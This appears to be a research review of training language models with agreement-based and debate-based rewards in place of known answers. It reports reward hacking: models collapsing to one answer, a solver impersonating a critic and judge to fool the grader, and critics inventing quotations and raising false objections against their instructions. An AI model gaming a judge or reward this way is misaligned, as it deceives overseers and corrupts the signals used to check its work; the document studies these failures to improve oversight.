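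Majority answers might therefore diverge from true answers in longer training, once the easy gains are gone. Samanta and colleagues repeated the cycle of debate and training up to three times. Llama-3B's debate accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.6% to 72.0% after the first cycle and 74.6% after the second, then fell to 70.8% after the third. Most other combinations of model and test still gained a little in the second or third cycle.

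Agreement also rose after training, with the share of Qwen-2B's GSM8K debates that ended unanimously going from 13.4% to 43.4%. In all three cases tested with 2,048 tokens, the share of a model's attempts that matched its own majority answer rose slightly more than accuracy did. On MathQA, for example, that share rose by 19.0 points and accuracy by 15.8.

MACA also needs a model that can sometimes solve the problems it is trained on. Before training, Qwen-2B solved none of the problems from a 2023 mathematics competition within 256 tokens, and it still scored zero after training.

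### Debate, Train, Evolve

*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses the group's answer to train a single model that works without debate. Three agents debate for up to five rounds and stop when they agree. The prompt requires each agent to say how its answer could be wrong, name a flaw in each of two peers' reasoning, and change its answer only if it adds a new reasoning step. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the GSM8K test, this prompt cut the rate at which agents adopted a wrong answer without new reasoning from 0.28 to 0.13.

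The trained model's response $y$ then earns

$$r = 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[y \text{ matches the group's answer}] + 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{correct format}] + 0.5\, e^{-|y|/120}$$

where $|y|$ is its length in tokens. A matching response earns at least 2 and any other at most 1, so a short guess can't beat a match. But when no attempt at a question matches the group's answer, only format and brevity separate the attempts, and Li and colleagues found that models can learn to guess under those conditions.

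After one cycle, all six models improved on GSM-Plus, by an average of 8.92 points. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 42.0% to 55.9%. The trained models beat the three-agent debates by an average of 2.4 points. But on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3%, and Srivastava and colleagues found that its training examples overused shortcuts that hurt its performance on easier questions.

A second training cycle helped little or reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus and 0.9 on GSM8K, and models with at least 7 billion parameters lost accuracy more often than they gained it. Making the small model's sampling less random reduced the drop in accuracy, probably because the model then drifted less from its earlier version.

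In these experiments GRPO scored higher than DPO (55.9% against 51.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM-Plus), whereas Samanta and colleagues found the opposite for most of their models. Which method works better therefore seems to depend on the set-up. Srivastava and colleagues say that they used no true answers, but their appendix lists an "answer correctness reward". The two statements are compatible if this reward is for matching the group's answer.

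### When the majority is right on 70% of questions

Training on majority answers can help because a group's majority answer is often more accurate than a single member's. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30, 40% of the time. A single attempt is right on 54% of the questions on average, but a vote among very many attempts is right on 70%.

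On one of the 30 questions, typically six of ten attempts give the same wrong answer and four give the right one. If matching the majority earns 1, the average reward is 0.6, so the wrong attempts get an advantage of +0.4 and the right ones get −0.6. With true labels, the right attempts would get +0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4.

If training continues until every attempt matches the original majority, a single attempt is right on 70% of questions, a gain of 16 points. A vote is still right on 70%, because every attempt now gives the same answer. On the remaining 30 questions, the share of attempts that are right falls from four in ten to none. A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer goes to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

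The majority answer of a small group is a weaker training signal. If each of three independent agents is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, a special case of the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). This is 65% for the 70 questions and 35% for the other 30, or 56% overall, only slightly better than one agent's 54%. A group can do better than this on open-ended questions, because agents that are wrong often give different answers, while agents that are right give the same one.

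### Why wrong labels can cancel out

This example treats each question separately, but training sums the changes from a whole batch of questions and applies them to one set of weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much this matters for a single model voting among its own attempts. With batches of about a hundred questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

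The harm therefore depends on whether mistakes on different questions push the model in the same direction. The total effect of unrelated errors across $B$ questions grows roughly as $\sqrt{B}$, while the useful signal eventually grows as $B$, so the signal outweighs the errors in a large batch. If random errors flip each true label with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the correct one. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the model still learns in the right direction, at 40% of the normal rate.

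Wilson and colleagues compared several rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base by estimating the cosine between each reward's expected update and the update from true answers. A cosine of 1 means that the two updates point the same way, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Sampling error can put an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Cosine |
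|---|---|---|
| Matching the majority answer | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, same share flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Matching a randomly chosen attempt | 18.9% | 0.96 |

The last row is the closest to a reward for pairwise agreement, because on average it rewards each answer in proportion to how many attempts share it. It favours common answers on every question, and its update deviated slightly but measurably from the intended direction. The attempts were independent, so the result doesn't cover the added pressure when agents in a debate read each other's answers.

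Even majority labels improved the model less than true answers did. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on each kind of label, then took a vote among 64 attempts at each problem on a mathematics test. The vote was right on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on majority answers and 84.5% after training on true answers. Errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which could matter over hundreds of steps. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to do worst where many questions share a misconception, as on TruthfulQA.

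### Accuracy collapses while agreement rises

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of training for much longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem 32 times, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it matched the current majority answer. Accuracy on three other competition tests peaked at roughly double its starting level. With two of the three training sets, it matched the accuracy reached by training with true answers.

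On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the reward for agreement jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This strategy is ideal for this reward because attempts that always give the same answer always match.

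*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions. After 846 training steps, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both responses earned the full reward because all attempts at each question agreed. Training had damaged the final answers in these responses, although the written reasoning was still correct.

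Training used 16 problems per step, so the peak on DAPO came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, less than one pass through the set. MACA's main runs covered at most 4,500 problems, counting repeats, and Wilson and colleagues' runs covered 5,120. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but the more encouraging experiments may have ended too early to show a decline.

Shafayat and colleagues tested several ways to prevent the collapse:

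- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a held-out 1% of DAPO. This works well, but it requires true answers to about 170 problems.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing what the majority said, and training stayed stable with similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing those with the largest majorities requires no true answers, and accuracy held up through three passes.

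MACA already has the second protection within each cycle, because it stores the majority answers before training begins. However, fixed labels may limit how much the model improves. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them produced much less of the improvement that true answers would. Their runs were short, so fresh labels may be better at first and fixed labels safer later. Training on easy problems, meanwhile, gives the model the least practice on the problems it most needs to learn.

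A small dataset can help too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on 30 test questions, the model settled on one answer to each, all attempts at a question then earned the same reward, and accuracy stayed high. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent the collapse.

### Paying for answers that match

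Before anyone trained language models this way, economists and computer scientists studied the similar problem of how to pay people for truthful answers that nobody can check. Under output agreement, two people answer the same question separately and earn a reward if their answers match. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014), Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen showed that this scheme draws out the participants' common knowledge, which may differ from what each privately has most reason to believe.

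Suppose an agent notices a detail that makes it 90% sure the answer is C, but it thinks there is an 80% chance that its peer will miss the detail and answer W. If the reward for a match is 1, answering W earns 0.8 on average and answering C earns at most 0.2. If both agents always answer 0, they earn the maximum reward, and neither can gain by changing its answer alone. Training can find this solution by trial and error, as it did on DAPO, without the language model having to work it out.

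Debate can reduce the first problem, because the agent can point out the detail before the final vote. However, Tang and colleagues' agreement reward would penalise the delay this causes.

Peer-prediction rules try to remove the reward for empty agreement. In a rule that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, agents $i$ and $j$ earn a point for matching on a shared question $q$ and lose one for matching on two different questions, $q'$ and $q''$:

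$$r = \mathbf{1}\big[a^{(i)}(q) = a^{(j)}(q)\big] - \mathbf{1}\big[a^{(i)}(q') = a^{(j)}(q'')\big]$$

With the subtraction, agents that always answer 0 would earn 1 − 1 = 0, which would remove the reward for the collapse on DAPO. On open-ended mathematics, the subtraction would barely reduce a normal group's reward, because unrelated problems rarely have the same answer.

To earn more than zero, agents need answers that depend on the question. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, half of the true answers are yes, and the two agents are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, with independent errors that are equally likely on both kinds of question. The expected reward is

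$$2\left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Two agents that are each right 80% of the time earn a reward of 0.18, and the reward falls to zero if either one guesses. But two agents that are each right only 20% of the time also earn 0.18. The rule therefore works only if agents are right more often than not, and the reward can't show whether they are.

It also assumes that agents reach their answers independently, which debate prevents by design. If one agent copies the other, they always match on the shared question and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5 however often they are wrong. They earn the same if both answer yes whenever the question has an even number of words. Waggoner and Chen showed that without some restriction on what the participants know, no scheme that lacks verification can do essentially better than eliciting common knowledge.

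A designer could restore some independence by running two separate debates on each question and rewarding agents when the two groups reach the same final answer. Agents could still persuade each other within a group, but copying a groupmate would not by itself produce a match with the other group. However, if both groups are copies of one model, they will share many of its mistakes, and the rule will reward those too.

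## Rewards from a judge instead of from agreement

Another way to train without known answers is to reward successful criticism instead of agreement. One model, the solver, proposes an answer, and another, the critic, is rewarded only if a judge model rejects that answer. When rewards depend on agreement, two copies of a model that share a misconception get the full reward for agreeing on it. In this design, the critic has an incentive to find the mistake.

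### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both solver and critic on competition mathematics. The solver wrote a solution, the critic wrote an objection, and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$. The judge's weights stayed fixed throughout. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

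| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, but the gain was only two points. The comparison uses four runs with a critic, three without one and one with known answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

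A designer without known answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so what happens after the peak matters more. Accuracy declined with the judge alone but levelled off near its peak with the critic.

Kenton and colleagues also measured how reliable the judge's verdicts were, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right and $q$ the share that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, then

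$$\text{MCC} = (a-b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.58. If the solver learns to make almost anything look convincing, the judge might accept 74 right answers and 23 wrong ones. The average reward would rise from 0.80 to 0.97, but the MCC would fall to 0.17. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily with the judge alone but stayed level for much longer with the critic.

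One solution from the judge-only runs shows how the solver misled the judge. The problem was to count the possible typing orders after lunch for a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile and has already typed letter 8. The solver answered 128, assuming that letter 9 had yet to arrive and would come first. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might receive it at any point in the afternoon. The solver then invented comments from a critic who found no flaws and a judge who was convinced, and the real judge accepted the answer. Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%.

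Tricks like this spread easily because they work on any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more readily than its mathematical skill did. A weakness in the judge therefore pushes the model in the same direction on many questions. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels did the most harm when they had this effect.

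Slower training may explain some of the benefit of adding a critic. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps.

Tests with a weaker judge don't rule this out. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts stayed reliable longest when the solver could reply to the critic, less long when the solver couldn't reply, and least long when there was no critic. But the solver's first answers received about a third of the training in the first setup, half in the second and all of it in the third. The higher peak is some evidence that the critic does more than slow training down. A longer judge-only run at the lower learning rate would be a better test.

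The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, its objections grew long and it won on almost every problem, and in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training by debate will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge.

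It is unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic with fixed weights did no better than the judge alone, and neither did a version that allowed draws. However, they cite a 2026 study that used repeated sampling instead of training. Critics helped in that study, but optimising them added little.

### What the critic learned

Some of the trained critic's objections were sound. In one debate, the solver used a cubic equation that needed three positive roots to calculate the minimum of an expression. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that the equation had only one real root at the solver's minimum, so the expression could never take that value. The judge correctly rejected the answer.

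When the solver is right, however, the critic can earn more from an unfounded objection than from an honest concession. If it concedes and all eight votes go to the solver, it earns 0. If it complains about the wording of the problem and one vote changes, it earns 0.125. Late in training, Kenton and colleagues' critic rarely conceded and often made such complaints, which sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

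The critic did this even when its instructions forbade it. In one prompt, the critic was an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions and would fail in its role if it misled the judge. In another, its task was to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way.

Kenton and colleagues also told some solvers to give convincing but incorrect answers. These solvers started with much lower accuracy, but the reward trained them to ignore the instruction, and their peak accuracy was similar to that of ordinary solvers.

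Difficulty judging the solutions is probably not the only reason the critic raises false objections. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, using known answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The model could learn to recognise a right answer but had trouble turning that knowledge into an argument this judge would accept.

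Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because they use only the solver's first answer after training. But the solver and the critic share one set of weights, so the trained model has also been trained to make false objections. It is no longer instructed to make them, and the experiments did not measure whether this training affects other tasks. Higher accuracy as a solver is therefore weak evidence that the model as a whole has become more truthful.

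The solver's score is flawed too, because the judge rules only on the final answer. A solution with false steps would probably still win if its result were correct.

### More accurate answers, less accurate verdicts

A smaller experiment from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had a similarly mixed result. Its solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on difficult school-competition problems rose under every reward. With the weaker judge, rewards from debate worked better than rewards from the judge alone and worse than rewards based on known answers, but each design was run only once. Kenton and colleagues note that the untrained model could already solve most problems of this kind, and they think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

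In the longer of the two debate formats, the weak judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. A stronger judge also began rejecting more correct solutions, but more gradually.

Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because training depends on differences in reward. As before, let the judge accept a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. A solver that is right with probability $p$ earns, on average,

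$$b + p\,(a-b)$$

A right answer gets more reward on average than a wrong one as long as $a$ is greater than $b$. For example, if harsh objections lower $a$ from 0.9 to 0.3 and $b$ from 0.4 to 0.05, the judge rejects most right answers, but a right answer still gets 0.25 more reward on average than a wrong one. That is down from 0.5, so the solver learns more slowly but in the same direction. The solver's own tricks are more dangerous. They raise $b$, which increases the solver's reward, so training reinforces them directly.

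In the longer format, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. It learned to say first that the solution appeared correct, then to call it wrong once the solver could no longer reply. A stability reward would penalise this reversal as a flip. Neither experiment tested such a penalty, and it would probably achieve little, because the critic could avoid it by calling the solution wrong from the start, as critics that spoke only once already did. The penalty would also apply to a critic that honestly noticed a mistake on a second reading.

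Changing who speaks last would address the problem more directly. When Kenton and colleagues gave the solver the last word before their weakened judge, the judge's verdicts improved, but the solver began to write in capitals and accuse the critic.

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), found that debate training can also improve the arguments themselves. The researchers trained Llama3-8B to debate questions about short stories from QuALITY, a reading test. One copy defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Training made the judge's decisions 4 percentage points more accurate. The judge's accuracy showed no such improvement when the researchers instead trained a model to persuade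 it without an opponent.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the model without an opponent quoted less. The debaters' success also carried over to another judge. Across stages of training, their win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the model without an opponent.

Refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where the models argued opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues also assigned the sides, so half of the speeches defended a false answer. Their reward taught the model to argue better for whichever answer it was assigned, and the gain in accuracy was in the judge's decisions.

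### Stability as a property of an argument

These critics could write whatever might sway the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the opponent only states probabilities. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.

The design addresses arguments whose flaw nobody can locate. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent that has to identify a false one will usually fail.

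In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its answer into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether its probability is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can assign 90% to each range. The prover can't find the factors either, so it has no reliable way to show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable.

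The rounds count down from $k = d$ to $k = 0$. The prover's reward in each round is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, s\,(z - \hat{p})$$

and the estimator's is $-r_k$. Here $\hat{p}$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. The prover sets $s$ to −1 if it thinks $\hat{p}$ is too high, +1 if too low and 0 if about right. To get $z$, the protocol draws truth values for the subclaims from the estimator's new probabilities and checks whether they make the claim true (1) or false (0). In the last round, $z$ comes from human judgement. For example, if the estimator gave a claim 0.9 but its new probabilities imply 0.6, a prover that said "too high" earns an average of $0.3\rho^{-k}$.

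Of these designs, this one comes closest to penalising flips. The estimator loses when its probabilities shift between rounds in a direction that the prover predicted. Tang and colleagues' stability reward would give the full reward to an estimator that is consistently wrong, but here that estimator loses in the final round, which has the largest weight. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the weights are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

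$\rho$ measures what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ probability of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho = 4$. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. A proof with 100 essential steps has $\rho = 100$, so a 1% chance of error at each step could make the proof certain to fail.

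Stability in this sense does not depend on whether agents keep their answers. Agents that never change their answers may rely on a fragile proof, and an agent may change its answer several times before finding a robust argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly if it can answer every subclaim, its arguments are stable, and training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds almost as well as it can to the prover's strategy. If a true answer has only unstable arguments, the prover loses on average, so the protocol errs towards rejection. Training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates before it gets a useful signal, which is about 1,000 when $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$.

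The first reported training test doesn't show whether this works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from QuALITY. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the original question, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

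Guan and Hou say in their abstract that agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that hardly changed can't have learned to exploit much. They also trained the estimator on a larger model's labels for every subclaim, whereas the protocol compares probabilities with outside judgement only in the last round. The result mainly shows that these small models did not learn to play the game.

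### What each kind of reward relies on

| | Agreement between agents | A judge's verdict, with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| What replaces known answers | The other agents' answers | A judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance |
| What has to hold | Agents are usually right, and their mistakes differ | The judge stays reliable while both players learn to influence it |
| How it fails | Agents settle on a shared mistake or give one answer to everything | The judge accepts persuasive wrong answers or rejects right ones |
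| Which answers it can score | Answers that a program can compare | Any answer that the judge can assess |

In the four example debates, the agreement reward gives the group that is wrong throughout the same score as the group that is right throughout. A judge could score the two groups differently, and a critic would at least have an incentive to look for the mistake, though it might not be able to see it. Kenton and colleagues use the same model as solver and critic, so the two probably share many blind spots, much as copies of one model do when they vote.

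A judge can reward long reports or code, where two good answers rarely match word for word. Kenton and colleagues developed their method with such tasks in mind but tested it only on mathematics. They expect that when a task has no objective answer, a judge will have more trouble separating sound reasoning from persuasive writing.

The two designs also differ in how easily a designer can notice that training has gone wrong. When a group collapses onto one answer, its agreement reward rises to the maximum, which looks like success. A judge without a critic has the same problem. With a critic, the two players' shares of the votes always add up to 1, so a designer can see when one player wins nearly every time, even without knowing the correct answers. An even split is only weak evidence that training is going well, since a judge voting at random would also produce one.

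None of these experiments trained the same model on the same problems with both kinds of reward, and their models and problems differ too much to rank the two methods. At their peak, Shafayat and colleagues' models, rewarded only for agreement, matched training on known answers on two of three training sets, while Kenton and colleagues' critic closed less than half of the gap. The critic's accuracy lasted, which seems to be its advantage, although Shafayat and colleagues also kept training stable by fixing the majority answers in advance. A fair comparison would need to continue well past the peak, because both agreement and a judge's approval can look like reliable rewards early in training.
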